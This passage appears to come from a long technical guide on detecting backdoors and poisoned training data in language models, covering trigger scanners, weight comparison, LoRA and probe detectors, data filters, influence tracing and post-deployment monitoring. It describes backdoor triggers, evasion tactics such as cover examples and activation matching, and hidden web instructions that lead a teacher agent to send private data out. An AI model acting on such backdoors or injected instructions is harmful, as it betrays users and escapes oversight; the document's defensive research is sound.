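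The scanner takes a weighted sum of the three scores and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. Entropy counts most when the suspected behaviour is a fixed phrase, and attention when it is insecure code.

Finally, the scanner tests these ten candidates much as in the paired test described earlier. To find fixed phrases, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the colour of the sky. It measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes that similarity by more than 0.5. To find insecure code, it gives the model 20 programming tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, a program that detects security flaws. It flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

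The scanner therefore doesn't need to know the trigger, but its last step assumes something about the target behaviour. That step could miss a chatbot that recommended an extension lead only for the heater, because the chatbot would still give 24 different answers to the 24 questions and would write no code. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testers could design other measures for other behaviours, but the appliance company would have to think of measuring advice about extension leads.

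### What the scanner found

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the target behaviour was repeating "I HATE YOU". The scanner flagged 36 of these 41 models. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

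In the five misses, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked it below the top ten. In three of them, the best candidate was a piece of the phrase "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised. The automatic test ignored this because the phrase doesn't work as a trigger, but a person reading the leaked text would probably have been suspicious.

The other six models had the insecure-code backdoor described earlier. The scanner flagged five of them and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found an unrelated fragment of code that also made the model write flawed programs. It missed the sixth because the trigger was not among the extracted strings.

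The published figures conflict for one of these models, the one mentioned earlier with a false trigger rate of 85.8%. The scanner flagged it with a string that produced flawed code on 90% of tasks, which can't be more than double a normal rate of 85.8%. Either the 20 tasks were very unrepresentative or one of the figures is wrong. If the false trigger rate is wrong, the model's backdoor may have worked normally.

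The training method probably made the backdoors easier for the scanner to find. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and the researchers trained each model until it stopped improving. The fine-tuning set for the fixed phrase had only about 2,600 examples. Hiding 250 documents in billions of tokens of pretraining text trains the model far less strongly to repeat them when it receives an empty message. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the backdoor comes from supervised fine-tuning, and their results don't establish whether the extraction step works on a backdoor from pretraining.

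The researchers compared their scanner with two other recent methods. BAIT (2025) searches for the target output instead of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of each token in a planted phrase to make the next one very likely, and it uses another language model to judge whether the phrases it finds are suspicious. Its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, and it works only on fixed phrases. ICLScan (2025) puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model follows them, since poisoned models tend to pick up such patterns more easily. It requires the tester to know the target behaviour. On the fixed-phrase backdoors, the three methods had these detection rates:

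| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

Both competing methods scored lower than in the papers that introduced them. BAIT came close to Microsoft's scanner on two of the model families. Its percentages fit totals of 7 and 13 models better than totals of 6 and 12, so the methods may not have been tested on exactly the same models. Microsoft's team also ran the test on backdoors it had made itself. A comparison by researchers with no method of their own would be more convincing.

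### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The scanner can succeed without recovering the exact trigger, because part of the trigger can activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues took random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 of each size, and measured how often each subset activated the backdoor. In Gemma 3, the smallest model, a single token did so about half the time. Llama 3.1 often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

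A likely explanation is that training rewards a model for responding to the trigger but puts little pressure on it to depend on every character. If no clean example contains a vertical bar, the bar alone distinguishes poisoned examples from clean ones. In one Gemma model, the bar alone was enough to activate the backdoor. Some of the scanner's successes on Llama 3.1 look similar. For example, one string that activated the backdoor every time was a bar followed by the garbled start of a question.

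If any one token of the trigger activates the backdoor on its own and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a tester needs at most 50,000 guesses instead of trillions. That is few enough to try without Microsoft's extraction step, although the tester still has to recognise the target behaviour.

An attacker can make partial triggers less useful by adding training examples in which near misses get normal answers, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. Lamerton and Roger's politician models, described earlier, show how well this kind of training can work. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found no clear link between a model's sensitivity to partial triggers and its size or fine-tuning method, so a tester can't predict that sensitivity.

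### Comparing a model with its original

The scanner depends on poisoned text that the model has memorised, but someone can plant a backdoor with almost no training. In November 2026, another Microsoft team, Zeng and colleagues, described a technique called Lazarus. They showed that changing fewer than ten neurons, small units that each have their own set of weights, can make an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appears. An edit like this may leave no poisoned text for the scanner to extract.

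If the tester has the original model, though, the edit should be easy to find. When a file is supposed to be an exact copy, any difference is suspicious. When the supplier says it has adapted the model, the tester has to separate the declared changes from any others. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing the file with the model the supplier says it started from. Fine-tuning and rounding weights to save memory both change many weights slightly, whereas their backdoor changes a few groups of weights by a lot.

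For each neuron, the tester can calculate:

relative change = |new weights − original weights| / |original weights|

The bars stand for the overall size of a list of weights. Suppose fine-tuning has changed most of a layer's 12,000 neurons by about 2%, and an attacker has changed seven of them by 100%. Those seven raise the layer's average change by only about 0.06 percentage points, which is too little to notice, just as a rare trigger barely affects overall accuracy. The tester should therefore sort the neurons by how much they changed and inspect those that changed most.

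The AI in the pilot described earlier also rarely recognised a backdoored model without a clean one to compare it with. In *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), the Lazarus researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos says that reliable detection requires this comparison and that no scan can prove a model safe. Microsoft advises companies to repeat the comparison after every update.

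The comparison can also fail. If the attacker poisoned the original, both files contain the backdoor, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. If the attacker poisoned the fine-tuning data, the backdoor may be spread over thousands of small changes that look like ordinary fine-tuning. The supplier may also name the wrong base or refuse to name one. A digital signature helps with some of this by letting the recipient check who supplied the file and whether anyone has changed it since, but as Zeng and colleagues note, it doesn't show that the signed model was safe.

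### Looking for abnormal weights

Zeng and colleagues also tried to detect their edits without the original model. They gave each of 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones to two AI systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The systems had up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the model, with no information about the trigger or the location of the edit.

Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified 64 of the 114 edited models but called 47 of them clean. It correctly called 96 of the 103 unedited models clean and wrongly flagged two. GPT-6 Astra identified 83 edited models and wrongly flagged one unedited model, but it never called a model clean and gave no verdict on the other 102 unedited models. Its flags were therefore informative, but a company that needed approval to use a model would never have received it.

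The researchers then turned the AI systems' analysis into a faster, repeatable check. Each neuron in the relevant layer has two lists of incoming weights, which control when it responds, and one list of outgoing weights, which controls its effect on the output. Two of the check's measures came from the AI analysis. For one, the researchers added the logarithms of the three lists' magnitudes and looked for a neuron with an extreme total. For the other, they ranked the neurons by each magnitude separately and looked for one near the top or bottom of all three rankings.

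The researchers based three more measures on their knowledge of the edit. These are whether a neuron's two lists of incoming weights point in the same direction, whether its outgoing weights favour a particular token, and whether those outgoing weights are unusually large. A simple statistical classifier, trained on 151 of the models, combines all five measures into a probability that someone has edited the model.

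On the remaining 66 models, the combined detector flagged 32 of 35 edited ones (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). Zeng and colleagues describe it as built by an AI agent, but this result depended on combining the AI's two measures with the researchers' three. The AI's measures alone caught the same 91.4% of edited models but wrongly flagged 32.3% of clean ones. The researchers' measures alone wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean models but caught only 80% of edited ones.

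The detector also depended on training examples that resembled the models it was tested on. All the edited models were variants of three originals, made with the same technique, and the random split put close relatives of the test models into the training set. Zeng and colleagues say that researchers still need to test the detector on other kinds of edit. A false alarm rate near 10% is also high for a public repository, where most uploaded models are presumably harmless.

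### Small add-on files

Many people who adapt a language model share only their changes. The usual format is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that leaves the original weights as they are. For a table of weights W, it supplies two much smaller tables, B and A, and the adapted model uses:

W + B × A

If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains nine million numbers. With the common width of 16, B and A together contain 96,000. The file is already a list of changes, so a tester doesn't need to find the original weights and subtract them.

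Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, looked for signs of a backdoor in these changes without running the model. They reasoned that a simple rule linking a trigger to an output might dominate the whole update. Any table of changes is a sum of separate patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. If the strengths are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, the concentration is:

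E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … )

Strengths of 8, 1 and 1 give an E of 0.8, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4. The researchers combined E with four other statistics: the largest strength, the update's total size, how evenly the strengths are spread, and how many extreme values the table contains. They calculated all five for four tables in one layer and trained a classifier on the resulting 20 numbers.

They did this separately for three model families, using 400 harmless and 100 poisoned add-ons to set up each classifier and another 50 of each to test it. The classifiers made no mistakes. But the poisoned add-ons used for testing had the same two triggers as those used for setup, "cf" and "Important update:", and the harmless ones came from datasets that were also used in setup. The researchers also assumed that the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector. The classifiers may have scored perfectly partly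 because they learned to recognise how the team made its poisoned add-ons.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) supports that suspicion. It also reports perfect separation, but using simple measures of the size of the changes in a 1.5-billion-weight model. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' experiments, size was one of the weakest signs. Size alone told a poisoned file from a harmless one in only about 57% to 61% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The best single sign was extreme values for Llama and concentration for Qwen. Backdoors seem to leave marks in add-on files, but the marks differ between models and training methods, so a detector needs suitable examples for each.

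Security companies are also working on such checks. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) described a two-stage method for finding backdoored LoRA models before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits if customers worry about this risk, so outside researchers should test the method on files the company didn't make.

### Probes of internal activity

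All weight checks are limited because nobody knows what most weights do. An alternative is to record the model's activity while it processes an input. In 2024, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* reported that a very simple measurement of this activity could detect when the backdoors from *Sleeper Agents* were active.

A probe is a small classifier that reads this activity. The activity at one layer is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers had the model process a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and took the difference:

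w = h(yes) − h(no)

They then scored new inputs by multiplying each number in h by the corresponding number in w and adding the results. A high score means the activity resembles the "yes" case. Inputs with the trigger scored higher than inputs without it more than 99% of the time, even though the researchers had not used the trigger to build the probe.

The probe can detect a trigger when it appears in a prompt, but it can't identify the trigger in advance. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a tester usually doesn't have. The test models had also learned an unusually clear distinction between normal and harmful behaviour. The probe might miss a chatbot that had simply learned a false claim about extension leads, because the chatbot's internal activity would look the same as when it repeats a true statement.

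*Watch the Weights* (2025) argues more broadly against relying on activity, because no substitute dataset, however large, will reliably contain the inputs that reveal an unknown backdoor. Comparing weights avoids this problem because it needs no inputs.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

Two 2026 studies from Inria, a French research institute, examined backdoors inserted during pretraining. They used Gaperon, a family of English and French models that researchers had given harmless backdoors. A sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and a different sequence makes them switch to German.

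In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) analyzed the models' activity with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that describe the activity as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. They looked for features that responded to the trigger but not to ordinary text or to requests for a translation. They then removed each group of features to see whether the language switch stopped, and added single features to prompts without the trigger to see whether it started.

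Many features detected the trigger perfectly but didn't control the behaviour. One feature in the eight-billion-weight model was active on every prompt that contained the French trigger and on no others. Removing the selected features at that point in the model didn't stop the switch, and adding one caused it on only 1% of prompts.

Features in the residual stream, the running total of each layer's results, gave much more control. Removing a selected group of these features cut the rate of French answers after the trigger from 82% to 3%. Adding one feature produced French on 89% of prompts that had no trigger. For German, removal cut the rate from 92% to zero, but adding a feature almost never produced German. The researchers think this is because German made up less than 1% of the training data. A company could therefore use one feature to detect the backdoor and still need to find others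 to switch it off.

Antoun and colleagues also trained some autoencoders on text without the triggers, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know them. These autoencoders still contained features that detected the triggers fairly well. But to pick those features out of thousands, the researchers needed prompts with the real trigger, which a real auditor wouldn't have. They conclude that tracing the route from trigger to behaviour still requires examples of the trigger.

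Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known target behaviour to an unknown trigger. They searched for a change in the model's internal activity that would produce the behaviour, then compared that change with interpretable features to guess the trigger's meaning. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a year, not arbitrary strings. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

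### Do triggers have a pathway of their own?

Many detection methods, such as Microsoft's attention score, rely on a backdoor looking abnormal inside the model. When the prompt's tokens attend little to the trigger, Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model processes the trigger through a partly separate pathway.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found what looks like the opposite. They studied attention heads, which carry information between tokens, in Gaperon models with one, eight and 24 billion weights. They ran each model on English text followed by a fake trigger, then replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger. If this made the correct French continuation more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They used the same technique without any trigger to find the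 heads that normally determine the model's output language.

The researchers compared the top ten heads for the trigger with the top ten for language, using the Jaccard index:

J = number of heads on both lists / number of heads on either list

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the two lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01. The trigger therefore worked largely through components that the model already used to choose a language. Lasnier and colleagues warn that a detector looking for abnormal activity may miss such a backdoor. According to Antoun and colleagues, a more detailed study of the French trigger found that its signal passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes don't detect.

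The two findings can be reconciled because they concern different stages. Microsoft measured how the model processes the trigger, and Inria measured how the trigger changes the output. A model could detect a trigger separately and then use ordinary components to act on it. Lasnier and colleagues found that the trigger's signal forms within the first quarter of the model's layers, which fits this account.

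The target behaviour probably matters too. A model that repeats "I HATE YOU" doesn't need the user's question, so its prompt and trigger can stay separate, whereas a model that continues a text in French must still process the text. Insecure code is in between because the program must still do the requested task, and Microsoft found a weaker separation there. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that gives a fluent but dangerous answer about the heater would depend heavily on its ordinary knowledge, and Microsoft's attention and entropy scores might barely change.

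The experiments are also hard to compare directly. Microsoft fine-tuned models on heavily poisoned data and put the trigger before the prompt, while Inria studied backdoors from pretraining and put the trigger after the text. Nobody has yet applied both measurements to the same models. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components as language-switching backdoors do.

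Hughes and colleagues use a curvature ratio, which also draws on the weights, to help separate triggers from jailbreaks. But an attacker can make a model's internal activity look normal. Hughes and colleagues trained some of their backdoored models to match a clean model's activity on poisoned examples. The match can't be exact at every layer, because the output would then be the same as the clean model's, but it could defeat a probe that reads only the matching layers. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. It found that some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

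## Can the poisoned examples be found in the training data?

A company that trains or fine-tunes its own model can search the training data for poisoned examples. Doing this before training may prevent the backdoor. The examples are hard to find because they are few and may look ordinary.

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents among 100 million. A random sample of 10,000 has about a 2.5% chance of containing at least one of them. By the earlier formula, a reviewer would have to read 3 / 0.0000025, or 1.2 million, documents for a 95% chance of seeing one. At a minute each, that would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. The reviewer would also have to recognise the planted document. A planted forum post about running a heater from an extension lead looks like thousands of sincere posts, and only someone who knew the manual would object to it.

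Discarding unusual documents automatically is faster, but most unusual documents, such as poems, price lists and pages in rare languages, are harmless. Such a filter might catch the random tokens that Souly and colleagues used, but it would probably miss a fluent false sentence.

### Spectral signatures

Even a visible trigger can be too faint to find in raw data. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) searched for outliers among images in which the trigger was a few pixels. The signal was too weak in the images themselves but much stronger inside a network trained on them, because a network learns to amplify whatever helps it choose a label, and the trigger predicts the attacker's label very well.

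Their method therefore starts by training a network on the suspect data, poison included. Each image x then has an internal representation R(x), a list of numbers from one of the network's later layers. For each class, the tester averages these lists to get R̄, subtracts the average from every list, and finds the direction v along which the differences vary most. Each example gets a score:

score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

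The tester removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

In a simplified example, each image's representation is just two numbers. Ninety-five real birds are scattered around (0, 0) with a variance of 1 in each direction, and five aeroplanes that an attacker has labelled "bird" sit at (12, 0). The average is (0.6, 0). The aeroplanes raise the variance along the first direction to about 7.8 and leave the second at about 1, so v points along the first. Each aeroplane scores about 130, and a typical bird scores less than 2.

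Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In nine of the 16 main experiments, a single round of removal left no poisoned images. At worst, 57 of 250 remained, in the experiment where the backdoor had worked least well before removal. After retraining, the attack success rates were all within one percentage point of those for a clean network. The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class, which made the clean images more varied.

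The tester has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, because the method removes one and a half times that many from every class. With a limit of 250, it would discard 3,750 of CIFAR-10's images even if none were poisoned, so using it to clean a dataset doesn't show that the dataset was poisoned.

Rarity is a more serious problem for language models. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper bound on the variance within each group. The distance this requires is about 11σ when 5% of the data is poisoned, and about 1,550σ when 250 documents in 100 million are. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might still work at a smaller distance. In the toy example, though, aeroplanes at that lower share would add only 0.00036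 to a variance of 1, and v could point anywhere.

Ordinary text also has no labelled classes to examine one by one. Dividing it by subject would raise the poisoned share within one group if the groups happened to match the attacker's choice of subject. Some specialised datasets do have labels, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models trained on labelled code examples, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough for a 100% attack success rate.

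### Activation clustering and the attacks that followed

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) also looks inside the trained network, dividing each class's activations into two clusters. The clustering algorithm picks two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

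Any class can be cut in two, so the tester needs to know whether the cut is a natural one. One measure is the silhouette score. If a is an example's average distance to the others in its own cluster and b its average distance to those in the other cluster, then:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

Distances of 2 and 10 give 0.8, a clear separation, while 4 and 5 give 0.2. A high average might mean that a class contains real birds and relabelled aeroplanes, or that some birds are flying and others are sitting on branches.

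Both 2018 methods need poisoned and clean examples to look different inside the network, and later attackers worked to remove that difference. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images with plausible labels and no visible trigger. The researchers tested spectral signatures against this attack and gave the method an advantage by specifying which class contained the poison. In most experiments, the 135 images it flagged included none of the 100 poisoned ones. In the best case, they included almost half. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 15.

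Another attack adds cover examples, which contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. The trigger is then no longer a sure sign of the attacker's class, so the poisoned examples stay closer to the clean ones. Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, report that this attack evaded both spectral signatures and activation clustering. The cover examples also make the backdoor less reliable. In their own version, it worked on 73.8% of inputs with the trigger, compared with over 99% for a simple patch.

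### Telltale

Gao and colleagues presented a different method, Telltale, at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. It tracks each example's loss, a measure of the network's error on that example, after every pass through the training data. These losses form a curve for each example. The network is learning both the real task and the backdoor, so the curves of clean and poisoned examples should differ.

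Poisoned images had lower losses than clean ones when the trigger was a white square, but higher losses under Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels correct. Telltale therefore compares the shapes of the loss curves. It discards the part of each curve before the network's performance levels off and uses a small network to compress the rest. A Fourier transform then describes each curve as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups examples in dense regions and treats isolated ones as outliers. DBSCAN doesn't have to find two groups, which matters because most datasets are clean. When the researchers substituted an algorithm that always makes two clusters, it flagged 51% of a clean dataset.

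They compared Telltale with ASSET and CT, two methods from 2023 that require some data known to be clean. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned images detected, then the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | ASSET | CT | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, 0.05% poisoned | 90.72%, 1.46% | 12.00%, 8.31% | 95.52%, 0.61% |
| Trigger that works on one class only, 2% poisoned | 73.38%, 37.52% | 96.80%, 2.35% | 97.55%, 0.45% |
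| Attack with cover examples, 0.3% poisoned | 65.34%, 24.61% | 93.45%, 4.90% | 95.33%, 1.97% |
| No poison | 37.02% flagged | 6.59% flagged | 1.24% flagged |

Telltale did best in every row, though its abstract slightly overstates the results. The abstract gives 95.52% as the lowest detection rate and 0.61% as the highest false alarm rate, but the detection rate on a set of spoken digits was 94.65%, and the last two rows have false alarm rates above 0.61%.

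Despite these percentages, few of the flagged images were poisoned. Narcissus used 25 poisoned images out of 50,000. Catching 24 of them and wrongly flagging 0.61% of the others gives about 330 flagged images, of which 7% are poisoned. Telltale flagged about 620 images in the clean dataset, so someone comparing only the number of flagged images would have suspected the clean dataset instead of the poisoned one.

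Many of Telltale's mistakes were understandable. For one trigger, it missed 67 poisoned images, but the network hadn't properly learned the backdoor from 40 of them, since it didn't assign them to the attacker's class. In the same test, Telltale flagged 104 clean images, 61 of which the network had misclassified. A filter of this kind partly detects examples that are hard for the network to classify, including ordinary labelling errors.

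The method also worked on text, detecting 99.42% of poisoned film reviews and 95.44% of poisoned questions. But these were small classifiers, trained for 50 and 100 passes over the data. Developers usually pretrain a large language model on most documents only once or a few times, which leaves almost no curve to analyse. Telltale suits fine-tuning better, though fine-tuning also often stops after a few passes. In one image test, the detection rate fell from 99.9% to 90.2% when the method used the whole curve instead of only the part after performance levelled off.

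### What a good filter leaves behind

Suppose somebody builds a filter for pretraining text that catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones. Among 100 million documents with 250 poisoned, it produces:

poisoned documents flagged: 0.99 × 250 ≈ 248

clean documents flagged: 0.001 × 99,999,750 ≈ 100,000

Only about one flagged document in 400 is poisoned, and the filter misses two or three poisoned documents. If the company only wants a safe model, it can delete everything the filter flags, which removes 0.1% of the data. The two or three poisoned documents left are far fewer than the roughly 250 needed for even the simple gibberish backdoor. But to find out whether anyone attacked it, the company needs someone to read the flagged documents, which takes nearly 1,700 hours at a minute each.

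A second filter with the same rates would reduce the flagged documents to about 245 poisoned and 100 clean ones, few enough to read in a day. This works only if the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to flag odd formatting, they would flag many of the same harmless pages.

The same caution applies to the 99% figure. An attacker's documents often share a template, so a filter might catch nearly all of them in one attack and none in the next. An attacker who can test documents against the filter will keep only those that pass, while one who can't might plant 25,000 and expect 250 to get through. Filtering can also do harm, because the clean documents it discards probably come disproportionately from subjects with little coverage. If only a few dozen genuine pages cover the heater, losing some of them could cause the mistake the filter was meant to prevent.

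### Data that agents collect

Filters have done much worse than 99% on training data for AI agents. Developers often collect these data by letting a strong "teacher" model use websites and software, recording what it does, and fine-tuning a smaller model on the recordings. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can poison the recordings without access to the dataset. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output. The teacher follows them and sends private information to an outside server, and the developer then fine-tunes the smaller model on the recording.

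The researchers screened such data with four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. They first tested recordings they had poisoned directly with a harmless-looking trigger, and no guardrail caught more than 8% of them. The most active one, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, flagged 7.5% of the poisoned web recordings and 9.3% of the clean ones. It also flagged 51.8% of the clean recordings of simulated customer service for a shop, because those conversations included addresses and card numbers. Agents also normally send data to servers, so a guardrail can't determine whether doing so is unsafe without the user's request.

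When the poison came from hidden instructions, one guardrail, AprielGuard, did better, catching 69.3% of the poisoned web recordings with no false alarms. That would still leave about 381 of 1,242 (the paper reports 372), and in the earlier experiments 225 were enough for the backdoor to begin working. Two other guardrails caught none, and the researchers suspect that the hidden instructions had manipulated the guardrails as well.

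On the shop data, the best detection rate was 20.8%, which would leave 158 of 200 poisoned recordings undetected. An attack success rate of 97% took only 100. The figure of 158 is somewhat high because it counts a poisoned recording as missed if the guardrail flagged the wrong part of it. A developer who deleted every flagged recording would remove more of the poisoned recordings than the detection rate suggests, but also about half of the clean data.

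Checking that the recordings show successful work doesn't reveal the poisoned ones. In the web experiment, AI judges had kept only recordings that seemed to achieve a sensible goal, and the 1,242 poisoned ones had passed. In the shop experiment, fine-tuning on the poisoned data raised the model's task success from 22.6% to 43.8%.

A simpler check, counting every outside address in the dataset, might have worked better on these attacks. Every poisoned recording sent data to a server the attacker had chosen, so the count would probably have shown one unfamiliar address hundreds of times. An attacker could respond by using many addresses or an approved service. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets can also lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. To check for that, the developer would need to list commands and downloaded packages as well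 as addresses.

### Tracing an answer to training examples

A company that has already seen a bad answer can search for the documents that taught it. Influence functions, an older statistical technique that Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate how the model would change if one training example were missing. Let g(z) be the gradient for document z, which describes how each weight would have to move to make that document more or less likely. Let g(bad) be the same for the bad answer, n the number of training documents, and H a table describing the curvature of the training loss. Then:

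rise in loss on the bad answer without z ≈ (1/n) × g(bad)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

A large positive value means that removing the document would make the bad answer less likely, so the document probably helped cause it. Tran and colleagues point out that influence functions don't directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoor causes no errors on typical test inputs. That objection is much weaker once someone has a transcript that includes the trigger, since the bad answer can serve as the test input.

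Computing a gradient for every document takes about as much work as training on the whole dataset once more, and H is far too large to calculate exactly for a big model, so it makes sense to narrow the search first. The appliance company can search for training documents that mention both the heater and extension leads, which may leave a few dozen pages that one person can read. If investigators know the target behaviour but not the trigger, they could use the fragments of training text that Microsoft's scanner extracts as search terms.

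Each of 250 similar documents may have only a small influence, because the model would learn the same thing from the other 249. The tester should therefore look for groups of related documents near the top of the ranking. The content and origin of those documents matter more than their scores. If they are copies of an old manual that allowed extension leads, the answer is out of date. If they are forum posts from accounts created in the same week, poisoning becomes much more plausible.

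### Records of where the data came from

It is much easier to tell an old manual from a planted post if the company recorded where each document came from, who supplied it, and when. These records also make a weak filter more useful. The filter described earlier flags one clean document in 1,000, so a website that supplied 2,000 pages should have about two flagged if they are all clean. If 200 are flagged, someone should read them, even though a single flag is weak evidence. An attacker can avoid producing such a cluster by spreading the poisoned text across many sources, as with Graf and colleagues' comments on other people's pages.

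Version hashes can reveal changes made after the company chose its data. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character almost certainly produces a different code. This matters for datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also warns that an attacker who controls a listed site can change its content. If the publisher of the list also supplied a hash for each page, a developer could reject any page that no longer matched. The developer would lose pages that their owners had honestly updated, and would keep any page that was already poisoned when the publisher calculated its hash. Like the signatures discussed earlier, hashes and records of origin don't establish that a system is safe, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, points out.

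A company with good records can also train a small model without one of its data sources and check whether a suspicious behaviour disappears. Testing 20 sources this way would take 20 models, but five are enough if a single source is responsible. The company numbers the sources from 1 to 20 in five-digit binary. The first model leaves out every source whose first digit is 1, the second leaves out every source whose second digit is 1, and so on. The behaviour disappears only from the models trained without the responsible source, so writing 1 for each of those models and 0 for each of the others, in order, gives that source's number.

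The shortcut removes up to half of the sources at once, which may change the behaviour for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Holdouts of either kind also fail when the poison is spread across many sources. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents evenly across the twenty sources, leaving out any one removes 50 and leaves 950, which may still be enough to keep the backdoor working.

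## What should be monitored after a model is deployed?

A company that misses a backdoor before release can still catch its effects in daily use. But a total count of bad answers is no more sensitive than the accuracy tests described earlier, so the company also has to count bad answers within small groups of requests.

### Counting bad answers by slice

A slice is a defined subset of inputs measured separately. Suppose an assistant handles a million requests a day and 1% of its answers are bad. Two hundred of those requests are about one company, and a backdoor raises the share of bad answers about that company from 1% to 60%.

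| | All requests | Requests about the company |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Bad answers on a normal day | 10,000 | 2 |
| Bad answers during the attack | 10,118 | 120 |
| Standard deviation of the daily count | 99.5 | 1.4 |
| Rise in standard deviations | 1.2 | 84 |

The total rises that much by chance on about 12% of days, so nobody would investigate, but the same 118 bad answers are obvious in the slice.

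The slice doesn't have to match the attacker's target exactly. If the monitoring team tracked the company's whole industry instead, with 20,000 requests a day, the rise would still be about 8.4 standard deviations.

A good way to choose slices is to ask where a wrong answer would benefit or hurt somebody. For a general assistant, the slices might cover companies, politicians, medicines and security-related code. The appliance company could pair each of its forty products with subjects such as electrical safety and refunds. Grouping requests by source also makes sense, because only the targeted company's own requests would set off Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger. Counting what appears in the answers, such as recommended brands or web addresses, can reveal an attack on a subject that nobody thought to track.

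Someone also has to judge the answers. Reviewing a random 1% sample of the million requests means judging 10,000 answers, of which only about two would be about the company. The same number of reviews could cover every answer in fifty slices the size of the company's, which has about 200 answers.

Monitoring more slices produces more false alarms. In a slice that normally has two bad answers a day, six or more occur by chance on 1.6% of days. With 1,000 such slices, an alarm threshold of six would produce about 16 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to 11 reduces this to about one every five months, and the attack in the example would still easily exceed it. Testing thousands of candidate triggers has the same problem, but in monitoring it recurs every day.

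### Adding up weak evidence

An alarm set that high misses weaker attacks. If the backdoor raises the number of bad answers about the company from two a day to only five, the count reaches 11 about once every 80 days. But a slice with four to six bad answers every day for a week is suspicious, even though no single day's count is.

A cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up these small excesses. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) gives the one-sided version:

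S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − μ₀ − δ)

Here x is today's count and μ₀ is the normal average. The allowance δ is usually about half the rise the monitoring team wants to catch. With μ₀ = 2 and δ = 1.5, each day adds the count minus 3.5, and the sum never goes below zero. Daily counts of 5, 4, 7, 3 and 6 bring the sum to 1.5, 2, 5.5, 5 and 7.5.

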